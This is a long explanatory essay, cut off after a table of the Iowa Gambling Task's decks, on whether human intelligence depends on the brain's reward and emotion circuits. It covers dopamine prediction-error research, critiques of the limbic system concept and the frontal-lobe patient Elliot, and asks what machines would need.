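# Whether human intelligence depends on the brain's reward and emotion circuits, and whether machines would need their counterparts

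## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on reward and emotion circuits?

People and other animals have brain circuits that register how good or bad things are, ready the body for danger and drive the search for food, company and safety. An older tradition in neuroscience held that these circuits handle the "animal" side of life and that intellect belongs to the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* (2014) describes more recent findings suggesting that emotion also contributes to higher abilities such as social decision-making. If that is right, it matters for how human thinking works, what sets people apart from other species, and what an engineer would have to build into a machine meant to match people.

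In this debate, "intelligence" means how well a system learns, plans, reasons and solves problems across a range of tasks. Consciousness, the fact that there is something it feels like to be a person, is a separate topic, because a system could in principle have a lot of one and little or none of the other.

### One choice, several circuits

Suppose a woman has two job offers. One is a secure job in her home town on a moderate salary. The other pays a third more, but it is in a city where she knows nobody, at a young company that may fail within a year. To choose between them, she needs to know the facts about each job, but she also has to weigh money against friends, and both against the chance of soon being out of work.

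Part of what she weighs is probably inborn. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, the Oxford neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2023) estimates that there are around a hundred "primary reinforcers", things that people or animals will work to get or to avoid without having to learn to. His list includes sweet tastes, pain, group acceptance, status and resources, control over one's own actions, solving an intellectual problem, and danger in moderate doses. Both jobs involve several of these. The salary figure is a "secondary" reinforcer, because a number in a contract becomes attractive only through association with other rewards. The list is tentative, and Rolls puts question marks beside some of the evolutionary explanations, but it shows how a modern choice could draw on old preferences.

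These are the structures that matter most for the example:

- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and helps regulate hunger, thirst, sexual arousal and the sleep cycle.
- Dopamine cells in the upper brainstem send a chemical signal to wide areas of the brain, and that signal affects both learning and the urge to act.
- The striatum, deep in each hemisphere, helps turn value into action and stores well-practised habits.
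- The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster in the temporal lobe, links sights and sounds to bodily reactions such as freezing or a racing heart.
- The insula, a folded-in patch of cortex, provides one of the routes by which judgements of value reach the heart, gut and other organs.
- The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, represents how rewarding or unpleasant a thing is at the moment.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps a person judge what options are worth and choose between them.

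Accounts of human choice rely mostly on the last two. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, reports a simple test for whether a region tracks a food's value or only its identity. When a person or a monkey eats a food until full, the food loses its value but is still the same food. The sensory areas respond to it much as before, while the response in the orbitofrontal cortex falls to zero. In the vmPFC, activity grows with the difference in value between the options and also correlates with the chooser's confidence. So when the woman pictures the new office and feels drawn to it, or pictures the company folding and feels her stomach tighten, the orbitofrontal cortex is plausibly supplying the values and the vmPFC comparing them. The neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex links those values to the actions needed to get each outcome.

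That story extrapolates a good deal from experiments whose rewards are mostly odours, flavours, touch, faces and sums of money. Nobody has recorded neurons while a person chose a career. In Rolls's scheme, people can also make choices through a separate reasoning system, tied to language, which lets them plan over many steps and can set goals that conflict with the ones their emotions favour. The woman might work out that the dull job will serve her better in ten years, and take it against her inclination.

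### The limbic system and its critics

Popular accounts group most of these structures under the name "limbic system". "Limbic" comes from the Latin for "border", and the nineteenth-century anatomist Paul Broca used it for a rim of cortex around the inner edge of each hemisphere. *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* (Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton, 2017) traces the link with emotion to James Papez, who proposed in 1937 that emotion arises in a loop running from the hippocampus through the hypothalamus and thalamus to the cingulate cortex and back. Paul MacLean then combined Broca's rim and Papez's loop into a "limbic system".

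If Karl Pribram's recollection is right, MacLean's original scheme left out the amygdala, now its most famous member. Pribram (2006) writes in *What makes humanity humane* that MacLean added it only after joining Pribram's project at Yale, where removing the amygdala in monkeys had tamed them and disrupted their fighting, fleeing, feeding and sexual behaviour.

This grouping has not held up well. Papez proposed his loop as a circuit for emotion, but Bubb and colleagues describe its parts as structures that researchers now tie strongly to memory, and most of its supposedly one-way connections run in both directions. Rolls (2015), in *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system*, argues for at least two systems. One, built around the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala, handles emotion and reward. It learns by linking a sight, sound or smell to a taste, a touch or a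 pain. The other, built around the hippocampus, stores events and can recover a whole episode from any fragment of it. On his account the two run independently, except that an emotion can be part of a stored memory.

The cingulate cortex makes the same trouble for the old concept. Rolls (2019), in *The cingulate cortex and limbic systems for emotion, action, and memory*, shows that its front part receives information about reward and punishment while its back part receives information about space and action, so that a single "limbic" structure ends up on both sides of the division. Even the membership list remains open. *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease*, a review from 2022, notes that researchers still have no consensus on which structures belong. (The vmPFC has a milder form of the problem. Rolls calls the term poorly defined anatomically, and it probably overlaps with the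 inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Two studies of "vmPFC damage" may therefore not concern quite the same tissue.)

MacLean made the limbic system part of a larger theory, the triune brain, which gets the brain's evolutionary history wrong. He held that the human forebrain preserves three formations, in order of age: a reptilian one for movement and basic life functions, a limbic one from early mammals for emotion, and a neocortex from recent mammals for intellect. If intellect were a late layer on top of emotion, the older circuits would seem to be something a designer could leave out of a machine. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) reports that specialists in nervous-system evolution unanimously reject the idea that newer structures were added over older ones, although psychology textbooks still repeat it. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners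 of all three supposed layers.

Some accounts of the brain are still layered. Rolls, for example, describes five levels of control over behaviour, from spinal reflexes up to reasoning, and says that evolution added each in turn, which is hard to reconcile with the specialists' verdict. One can accept that some circuits regulate others without accepting his chronology, but a circuit's age is no reason to think it dispensable.

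"Reward and emotion circuits" can still be defined clearly enough to discuss, as the structures that register bodily needs, assign value to things and outcomes, and use that value to drive learning, prepare the body and guide action. The seven structures listed above fit this definition. The hippocampus receives value signals from them but does not fit it. Because the term groups structures more by function than by location, its boundaries are imprecise. The circuits also include parts of the cortex, namely the orbitofrontal cortex and vmPFC, so the term does not fit a contrast between emotion and cortex.

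### Emotion, feeling, motivation, reward and value

An emotion is a coordinated change in attention, body and readiness to act. A feeling is the conscious experience of that change. Similarly, *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022) reports that the neurologist Antonio Damasio defines emotions as bodily reactions that prepare an animal for adaptive behaviour, and feelings as mental representations of those reactions.

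Some researchers reject this separation, as Berridge (2018) describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats made the amygdala famous as the seat of fear, now holds that the conscious feeling is the essence of an emotion, and he has withdrawn his phrase "fear system" for the circuits that detect threats. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that emotions require concepts that only people have. The disagreement is partly about words, but whether the bodily and behavioural side of an emotion can occur without the feeling is a factual question, and Berridge has evidence that it can. In one experiment, people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but thirsty participants who had been shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it. Angry faces had the opposite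 effect. Berridge admits that the response to a flashed face falls well short of a full emotion, but a positive or negative reaction that people did not report still changed what they did.

Rolls uses a narrower definition, which is useful because it ties emotion to learning. He defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, fail to arrive or stop. If the company offering higher pay withdraws its offer, the woman will be angry if she can do something about it and sad if she cannot. He defines motivation as the state in which someone acts to get a reward they anticipate. Berridge adds a distinction within reward between "wanting" (the pull toward a thing) and "liking" (the pleasure of having it). The two can occur separately. Under some conditions, for example, cocaine addicts work for doses too small to give them any sensation they can report.

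Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and reward, has two similar concepts for machines. A reward function is the rule that determines how good or bad an outcome is for a learner. A value function is the learner's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The first month at the young company might be lonely and exhausting, which is low reward, but still have high value because of what it leads to. When an outcome is better or worse than expected, the learner uses the difference, called the reward prediction error, to correct its estimate.

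Reinforcement learning only partly matches emotion. According to *Emotion*, an entry in an online text on computational neuroscience, reinforcement learning usually reduces everything to a single number, whereas an animal has many separate needs, each satisfied to some degree at a given moment.

Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the theory of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly inborn and supplies drives and rewards. He places the hypothalamus and brainstem in the steering subsystem and the cortex, striatum and amygdala in the learning subsystem, so the reward and emotion circuits include parts of both.

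### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that intelligence depends on reward and emotion circuits can mean any of three things. The human-dependence claim is that human thinking, given how the brain is built, needs these circuits to work well. The human-advantage claim is that these circuits explain what humans do better than other animals or machines. The necessity claim is that any system, whatever it is made of, needs counterparts of these circuits to reach human-level performance. People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another, though it may not support both.

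Human intelligence may depend on the reward and emotion circuits in the same way it depends on blood. A person's thinking fails within minutes if blood stops reaching the brain, but blood does not explain why people are more intelligent than mice, and a computer runs without it. *Emotion* supports part of this comparison, describing emotion as widely shared across the animal kingdom, while the human brain adds a much larger neocortex. If the comparison holds, the woman might be unable to choose sensibly without her orbitofrontal cortex, but her advantage over a chimpanzee would still come from something else.

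Human advantage can also be true on its own. The same entry cites Michael Tomasello's argument that people have a drive to share that even chimpanzees lack, and that this drive lets knowledge accumulate over generations. If that accumulated knowledge accounts for the whole human lead, a person born without the drive, and with otherwise weak emotions, might still think perfectly well after growing up among people who had it and taught her what they knew. A machine might get the same benefit by reading books.

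The necessity claim, that every capable system needs counterparts of the reward and emotion circuits, does not imply that human intelligence depends on the circuits themselves. Suppose that any capable agent must have some means of ranking outcomes, and that in people the reasoning system can take over the ranking when the usual circuits fail. Then the necessity claim is true, but human thinking does not depend on those particular circuits. Whether the human brain has that kind of backup is a question for the study of brain damage. And if every mammal has some such ranking system, having one gives humans no advantage over other mammals.

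### Needed when, and needed as what

A circuit may be essential for learning an ability but play no part in using it later. Habits are the clearest example. Early in training, an animal that has just eaten its fill of a food will not work for more of it. After long practice, it keeps responding to the cue even when it no longer values the food. Rolls takes this to show that value and the emotion that accompanies it guide learning, but stop guiding the behaviour as it becomes automatic.

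How far this carries over to thinking is unclear. The job decision is new to the woman, so she cannot make it by habit. But many of the skills she uses, such as reading a contract or comparing rents, are ones she practised years ago, perhaps motivated by praise, curiosity or fear of failing a test. An injury in adulthood removes a circuit after decades of such learning. If her skills survive the injury, that is evidence that she does not need the circuit to use them, but it is little evidence about whether she could have acquired them without it.

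A second ambiguity is whether intelligence needs the circuits themselves or only what they do. A patient with failed kidneys needs filtered blood, and a dialysis machine can provide it. Similarly, a finding that people choose badly after losing the vmPFC shows that they need that tissue, or at least that nothing else in their brains replaces it in time. It doesn't show whether a machine could get the same result from a different mechanism.

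The strength of the necessity claim then depends largely on how specifically one describes the function. If the function is "some way of telling better outcomes from worse ones", even a chess program has it, and the claim is close to a truism. The claim becomes very bold if the function is "many competing bodily needs, each with its own drive, regulated through a heart and a gut", which hardly any machine would have. The versions worth testing lie between these two, for instance that a capable system needs inborn goals of some kind, that it needs a running estimate of risk, or that it needs a signal that makes it drop a plan that has stopped working.

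## How do the brain's reward and risk signals guide learning and choice?

Most research on the brain's reward signals concerns dopamine, and most dopamine research starts from the reward prediction error. Computer scientists had an exact formula for this error before anyone connected it to the brain. Researchers can use the formula to predict what a dopamine cell will do at each moment of an experiment, then test that prediction.

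### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought temporal-difference learning, the method behind the formula, into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, according to Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. The error is:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

A state is the situation the learner is in, such as "the light has just come on". The value function, V, gives the reward the learner expects from a given state onward. The reward that arrives on the way to the next state is r. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is δ (delta), which is positive when things have turned out, or now look, better than the learner expected. After each step, the learner corrects V(current state) by adding δ multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

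Suppose a monkey sees a light and, two seconds later, gets a drop of juice worth 1. The wait has two states, "light" and "pause". Both states start with a value of 0, γ is 1, and the learning rate is one half. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the state before it stays at 0.

On the first trial the light produces no error, because the monkey doesn't yet expect anything from it. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(pause) rises to 0.5. On the second trial the step from light to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, although no juice has arrived yet, and V(light) rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By the third trial the light produces an error of 0.25, because it takes the monkey from a state worth nothing to one worth 0.25. On the eleventh trial the experimenter withholds the juice.

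| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error midway | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11 (no juice) | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The error moves from the juice to the light as the monkey learns, and it turns sharply negative when the expected juice does not come.

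This method lets the learner learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, and it then has to work out which turn was the mistake. If each position has a value, the wrong turn produces a negative error as soon as the rat makes it.

The formula also explains an odd result called blocking. Researchers first teach a rat that a light predicts food, then present the light together with a sound, again followed by food. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound. It already expected the food, so δ is zero when the food arrives and there is no error to correct.

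### What dopamine cells do

Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine cells in awake monkeys during a task much like the worked example. A small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it got juice. Early in training, most cells fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the cells fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. No sight or sound marked that moment, so the monkey's brain must have stored when the juice was due as well as the fact that it was coming.

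This closely matches trials 1, 10 and 11 in the table. But the burst carries little detail about the reward. The cells responded in the same way to apple as to juice, and between 55 and 80 per cent of them showed each response. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other brain structures must keep track of what the reward was, and the orbitofrontal cortex is an obvious candidate.

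The same number, δ, could guide choice as well as learning. In the simplest scheme, an animal continues what it is doing while δ is positive and tries something else at random when it isn't. Schultz and colleagues report that this rule accounts for how bees forage among flowers with variable yields.

Recordings can't show that the bursts cause the learning. To test whether they do, researchers use optogenetics, in which they make chosen cells in a living animal sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* treats the prediction-error theory as the standard view and cites both recordings and optogenetic experiments in support of it.

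In the original theory, all dopamine cells send roughly the same signal, based on the average expected reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) reanalysed recordings from mice in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* and found that the cells' signals differ. On each trial, a mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, at random. A 5-microlitre drop raised the firing of 13 out of 40 cells significantly above baseline and lowered that of 10 others significantly below it, as if the drop were better than expected for some cells and worse than expected for others. These differences were stable, since the amount that left a cell's firing at baseline in one half of the trials predicted the amount that did so in the other half.

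Dabney and colleagues explain this by supposing that the cells weigh good and bad surprises unequally. If a cue is followed by a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, a learner that corrects equally for both kinds of surprise settles on a value of 0.5. A learner that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 0.75, because only there do its upward corrections (3 × 0.25) balance its downward ones (1 × 0.75). With the weights reversed, the value settles at 0.25. Together, learners with different weights represent the whole range of outcomes. The mouse cells fitted this scheme. Those that responded more steeply to good surprises also tended to have higher break-even points, and the researchers could reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards from the cells' responses.

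### Prediction forwards or inference backwards?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a serious rival to the theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their account, animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it, and a dopamine response marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

The forward association, from cue to reward, can differ greatly from the backward one, from reward to cue. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each straight after a tone. Only 10 per cent of tones lead to a reward, so the forward association is weak, but a tone came before every reward, so the backward association is perfect. An animal that stores the backward figure can still use Bayes' rule to work out what to expect from a tone. It multiplies the backward figure by the ratio of rewards to tones, which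 gives 1 × 10/100, or 10 per cent.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which they expected the theories to make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest at first, when the drops are most surprising, and then decline slightly. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed time to learn that they liked sugar water.

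Several other results supported the same conclusion. Dopamine responses to a cue appeared long before the mice began licking in anticipation, whereas a signal that teaches the value behind the licking should develop along with the licking. The researchers also did not see the error pass through the middle of the wait, as it does in the table's third column, although they acknowledge that another study reported a gradual shift of this kind. When they suppressed dopamine cells between the second of two cues and the reward, every mouse still learned the task.

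The weak point of these tests is that temporal-difference learning makes no predictions until researchers define the animal's states. A mouse waiting for sugar might treat the whole wait as one state, divide it into many, or keep track of the time since the last drop. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every possible choice of states. Their results are evidence against the theory with its usual states at one site in the brain, not against prediction errors in general. Defenders can also complicate the model in other ways. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, for instance, keeps the prediction error but lets learned values fade at different rates in different parts of the striatum.

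Another group of researchers accepts that dopamine signals prediction errors but rejects the idea that the errors are about value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues (2020) stimulated rats' dopamine cells while the rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned what each cue led to, even when it led only to another worthless cue. The cues did not become attractive in themselves, as they should have if a burst of dopamine simply adds value to whatever came before it. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) gave rats the reward before the cue. The rats still learned about the cue, but not if the researchers had silenced their dopamine cells at the transition from reward to cue. Both results suggest a general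 teaching signal, which an animal could use to build a map of its surroundings as well as to learn the value of what it finds there.

The newest evidence for the backward account concerns forgetting. In a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues taught mice that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. Some mice then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking in response. When A was rewarded again, they relearned it within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Other mice heard unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it. On the backward account, every reward that arrives without A weakens the memory that A comes before rewards, but hearing A without a reward does not.

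Prediction-error theorists already explained why memories survive by supposing that the animal infers a new hidden context, in which A no longer brings a reward, and keeps the old memory for the old context. On that account, several days of A alone should have protected the memory. The researchers gave a further group those days, followed by sessions of rewarded B trials, and the memory of A still weakened. In a separate experiment, suppressing dopamine at the moment of the B rewards protected it. One hidden-context model reproduced the results from the first two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine, and Jeong and colleagues allow that this failure might come from details of that model.

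In February 2026 the same laboratory, led by Vijay Namboodiri in San Francisco, published a result that is harder to dismiss as a matter of modelling choices. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of mice identical pairings of a tone with sugar, either 60 or 600 seconds apart. The mice needed about 94 pairings to learn with the short gap and about 9 with the long gap. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 pairings with the short gap and fewer than 4 with the long gap. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so nine out of ten pairings on the 60-second schedule had apparently taught the mice nothing extra. Temporal-difference models can be made to fit this result because their learning rate is a free parameter, but they gave no reason to expect it. The backward account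 does give a reason, because it ties the amount learned from each reward to the time between rewards.

The dispute is still unresolved. Qian and colleagues have defended forward-looking prediction against this laboratory's backward-looking account, and the most striking evidence for the backward-looking account comes from one research group and partly from a preprint. The classic monkey recordings don't settle the dispute, because the backward-looking account reproduces most of them. The disagreement matters less for the question of what intelligence needs, because both camps describe dopamine as helping an animal learn which events go with outcomes it cares about. They disagree about the calculation involved.

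### Wanting, liking and learning

Besides its role in learning from prediction errors, dopamine affects how an animal acts on what it has already learned. *Putting desire on a budget* compares two views of what dopamine does. In the reinforcement-learning view, dopamine changes connections between cortex and striatum, and so changes what the animal values. In the incentive view, which includes Kent Berridge's idea of "wanting", dopamine affects how strongly existing values motivate the animal to act.

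Berridge separates both from "liking". Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, and he used these expressions to measure pleasure without making the animal work for anything. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine in the relevant areas still made the normal faces when he put sugar in their mouths, but they didn't go and get it themselves.

Mice bred without dopamine show the same thing more starkly. In the 1990s, Richard Palmiter's laboratory in Seattle produced mice whose dopamine cells couldn't make dopamine. The pups fed at first, but within a few weeks they moved very little, stopped eating and drinking, and starved with food beside them. Daily injections of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, kept them alive. Each dose wore off within hours, so researchers could test the same mouse with and without dopamine. Without it, the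 mice still preferred sweetened water to plain water when they drank. In a later experiment, the researchers gave dopamine-free mice caffeine to get them moving and trained them to find food in a T-shaped maze. Once L-DOPA restored their dopamine, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. These results suggest that an animal without dopamine can like a reward and learn where to find it, but will hardly seek it.

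That conclusion has limits, because the mice had dopamine for part of every day, so they had not grown up entirely without it, and finding one arm of a maze is a simple task. Other experiments show that dopamine affects learning. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food, and mice need dopamine signalling in the nucleus accumbens to learn to lick in anticipation.

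One experiment points the opposite way from the work on the Seattle mice. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulating dopamine cells at the time of a reward could make mice seek the reward and keep seeking it, but stimulating them in place of the cue did not set off the seeking. In this experiment, bursts of dopamine helped the mice learn but did not prompt them to act. The two findings may be compatible, because dopamine has a steady background level as well as brief bursts. The Seattle mice lacked both, while Dudman added only bursts. If the background level gets an animal moving and the bursts help it learn, that would explain both results, though neither experiment tested this directly.

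### Risk and loss

A certain payment of £50 has the same average as a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. A learner that stores only the average can't tell them apart, but most people can, and the woman choosing between the two jobs should be able to. The standard measure of the difference is variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. It is 0 for the certain payment and 2,500 for the coin toss.

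A mixture of optimistic and pessimistic cells gives the brain one way to represent risk. For the certain £50, all their predictions settle at £50. For the coin toss, the predictions of the learners with three-to-one weights settle at £75 and £25, so the gap between predictions grows with the risk. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in single cells of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, much closer to where decisions take place. Neither finding shows that animals use this gap when they choose, which Dabney and colleagues raise as an open question.

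Brain scans suggest that the insula carries a more direct signal of risk. Kerstin Preuschoff and colleagues had volunteers bet on which of two cards would be higher, a game in which the variance of the payoff can change independently of its average. Activity in the front of the insula tracked the variance of the bet and, once the card appeared, the error in the estimate of that variance. A learner could use this error to correct its estimate of risk, just as it uses δ to correct its estimate of reward. However, the scans show only that activity and risk were correlated, and the insula also carries signals to the heart and gut, so some of the activity might be part of the bodily reaction.

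Dopamine cells seem poorly suited to signaling loss, which differs from variance. In the monkey recordings, the cells fired less when a reward failed to come, but puffs of air on the hand did not produce the bursts that rewards did, and very few cells responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. Firing also can't drop below zero, which limits how much a dip can convey. Schultz and colleagues suggested that some other system might treat a missing reward as a punishment and signal how bad it was.

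The amygdala takes part in responses to threat, but Rolls notes that its connections back to the cortex are weak in humans, which is a reason to doubt that it supplies the considered judgement that an option is too dangerous. It also does more than detect losses, since Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, lists it among the areas where some cells signal errors in predicted reward. Better evidence comes from what patients can and cannot do after damage to these structures.

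Learning from punishment may follow the same rules as learning from reward. When Burke and colleagues paired a cue with a mild shock instead of sugar and tripled the time between shocks, mice learned to freeze at the cue after a third as many pairings.

### Memory, attention and effort

These signals affect memory as well as immediate choices. In the frontal cortex, dopamine strongly affects working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. Reward also affects which experiences are remembered over the long term. Rolls proposes that the orbitofrontal, anterior cingulate and ventromedial prefrontal cortex influence the storage of long-term memories partly through cells that release acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. If so, events that mattered are more likely to be remembered when they are relevant to a later decision.

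Novelty plays a large part in attention. Kutlu et al. (2022) found that new but meaningless stimuli released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response shrank as the mice got used to them. A familiar stimulus is then harder to learn about if it later begins to predict something. The researchers could change how well the mice learned about a stimulus by raising or lowering the dopamine response while they were getting used to it. A pure value signal shouldn't respond to a worthless stimulus. But Rolls counts novelty among the inborn rewards, and a defender of the prediction-error theory could say that a new sound has a little value until it becomes boring.

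It is less clear what an animal should attend to once cues are familiar. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two older theories that give opposite answers. In one, animals attend to cues that have reliably predicted rewards. In the other, they attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain, because they can still learn from them. Both policies are sensible, the first for using existing knowledge and the second for gaining more, and an animal probably needs some of each.

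An animal's effort depends on how often it has recently been rewarded. Rats in a choice task start the next trial sooner when recent trials have been rewarded, and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rises with the rate of reward. This fits the dopamine-free mice, which knew where the food was but didn't go to it. Acting sooner also makes sense when rewards are plentiful, because an idle animal misses more of them.

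### The same computations without neurons

Schultz and colleagues write that a nervous system needs four things to compute a prediction error: a measure of reward, a measure of how its prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the sum to wherever it makes predictions. None of these requirements is specific to nervous systems. The worked example with the light and the juice meets all four with two stored numbers and some arithmetic. The backward account needs Bayes' rule and a record of what came before each reward. Tracking risk requires several estimates instead of one, or a running estimate of variance, and a novelty signal requires only some record of what the learner has met before.

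Engineers have used these computations without any brain tissue, and ideas have passed between neuroscience and AI in both directions. Temporal-difference learning began with data on animal behaviour, became a working method in software, and then helped to explain dopamine recordings. Learning a whole range of outcomes was an AI technique first, and it could at least double the performance of some systems, so Dabney and colleagues looked for it in mice.

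So a machine could have the functions described here without dopamine, an amygdala or anything physically like them. This doesn't show that a machine must have those functions to be intelligent, as the necessity claim requires. The formula also doesn't specify where the reward, r, comes from. Schultz and colleagues observe that design goals determine it in an engineered system. In an animal, much of it comes from inborn preferences and bodily needs, and whether a capable machine would need rewards of that kind is a separate question.

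## What happens to intelligence when these circuits are damaged?

If human thinking needs the reward and emotion circuits, damage to them should impair it. Researchers can't remove part of a healthy person's brain to test this, so they study people who have lost brain tissue to tumours, strokes, infections or accidents. The patient they cite most often is a man who had a brain tumour.

### The patient called Elliot

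Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported the case in 1985 under the initials EVR. Damasio called the patient Elliot in *Descartes' Error* nine years later. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible, at home and at work, until he had surgery for the tumour at 35. It had grown from the membranes just above his nasal cavities to the size of a small orange, compressing both frontal lobes from below. The surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had destroyed. Scans later showed that the vmPFC was damaged most. On the right side, Elliot had also lost the white matter at the core of the frontal lobe, so much of that lobe no longer worked.

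He scored average or superior on every part of a standard adult intelligence test. He also passed tests that patients with frontal damage often fail. In one, he sorted cards by colour, shape or number and adapted quickly each time the examiner changed the rule without warning. In another, he made sensible guesses at quantities that nobody knows offhand, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

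Outside the laboratory he failed repeatedly. At work he might start sorting a client's documents and then spend the whole day reading one of them, or spend an afternoon considering whether to sort by date or by size. He ignored his colleagues' advice and lost that job, then others. Despite his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, married a woman his family disapproved of, and divorced again. According to the 1985 report, he could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant, even driving to each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

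Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested Elliot's knowledge of how people behave and found it intact. Elliot could list ways to placate a spouse after breaking a flower pot, predict how a scene in a cartoon would turn out, and explain how a newcomer might make friends. He reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as most men of his background. After listing many workable options in one session, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio points out that in most of these tests Elliot had to produce options but never choose one. In real life, other people also react to what one does, and each reaction creates a new problem to solve.

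Damasio was slow to notice how little emotion Elliot showed. Elliot described the ruin of his life as calmly as if it had happened to someone else. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that such things had once moved him and no longer did. By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

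Popular versions of Elliot's story simplify it. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, writes that he lost his job for spending entire afternoons deciding how to file one document, and that he could not act on anything he knew. In Damasio's account, the filing is one example of a wider problem at work, and Elliot still married, invested and started companies. He also kept some emotion: he had a quiet sense of humour and very occasionally lost his temper. These details matter because the case now appears in arguments about AI, including one by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Elliot is a poor example of a man who lost only his emotions. Still, if intelligence includes planning, he lost a good deal of it, even though an intelligence test could not detect the loss.

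### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explained the pairing of flat emotion and bad decisions with what he calls the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). A critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, sets out the theory in detail. It works roughly like this:

1. Something turns out well or badly, and the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach.
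2. The vmPFC links that kind of situation with that bodily state.
3. When the person later considers a similar option, the vmPFC brings the state back. It can do so through the body itself (the "body loop") or by having the brain simulate the change without waiting for the body (the "as-if loop").
4. The state marks the option as promising or dangerous and helps to keep it in mind. The person may or may not notice this happening.
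5. The person drops the options with bad marks and reasons carefully about the few that remain.

On this account, the woman with two job offers does not have to work through every possible future in the new city. Her stomach tightens at some, and she spends her time on the others. Without markers, she would have to weigh every option by logic alone, and in an uncertain situation she could never finish. Like Elliot, who did both, she would either deliberate endlessly or settle on something most people would dismiss at once.

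### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa needed a test that Elliot would fail, and Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced one in 1994. The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells the player that some decks are worse than others, but not which ones or when the game will end. The game stops after 100 cards.

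| Deck | Reward per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $35 to $150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, from $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

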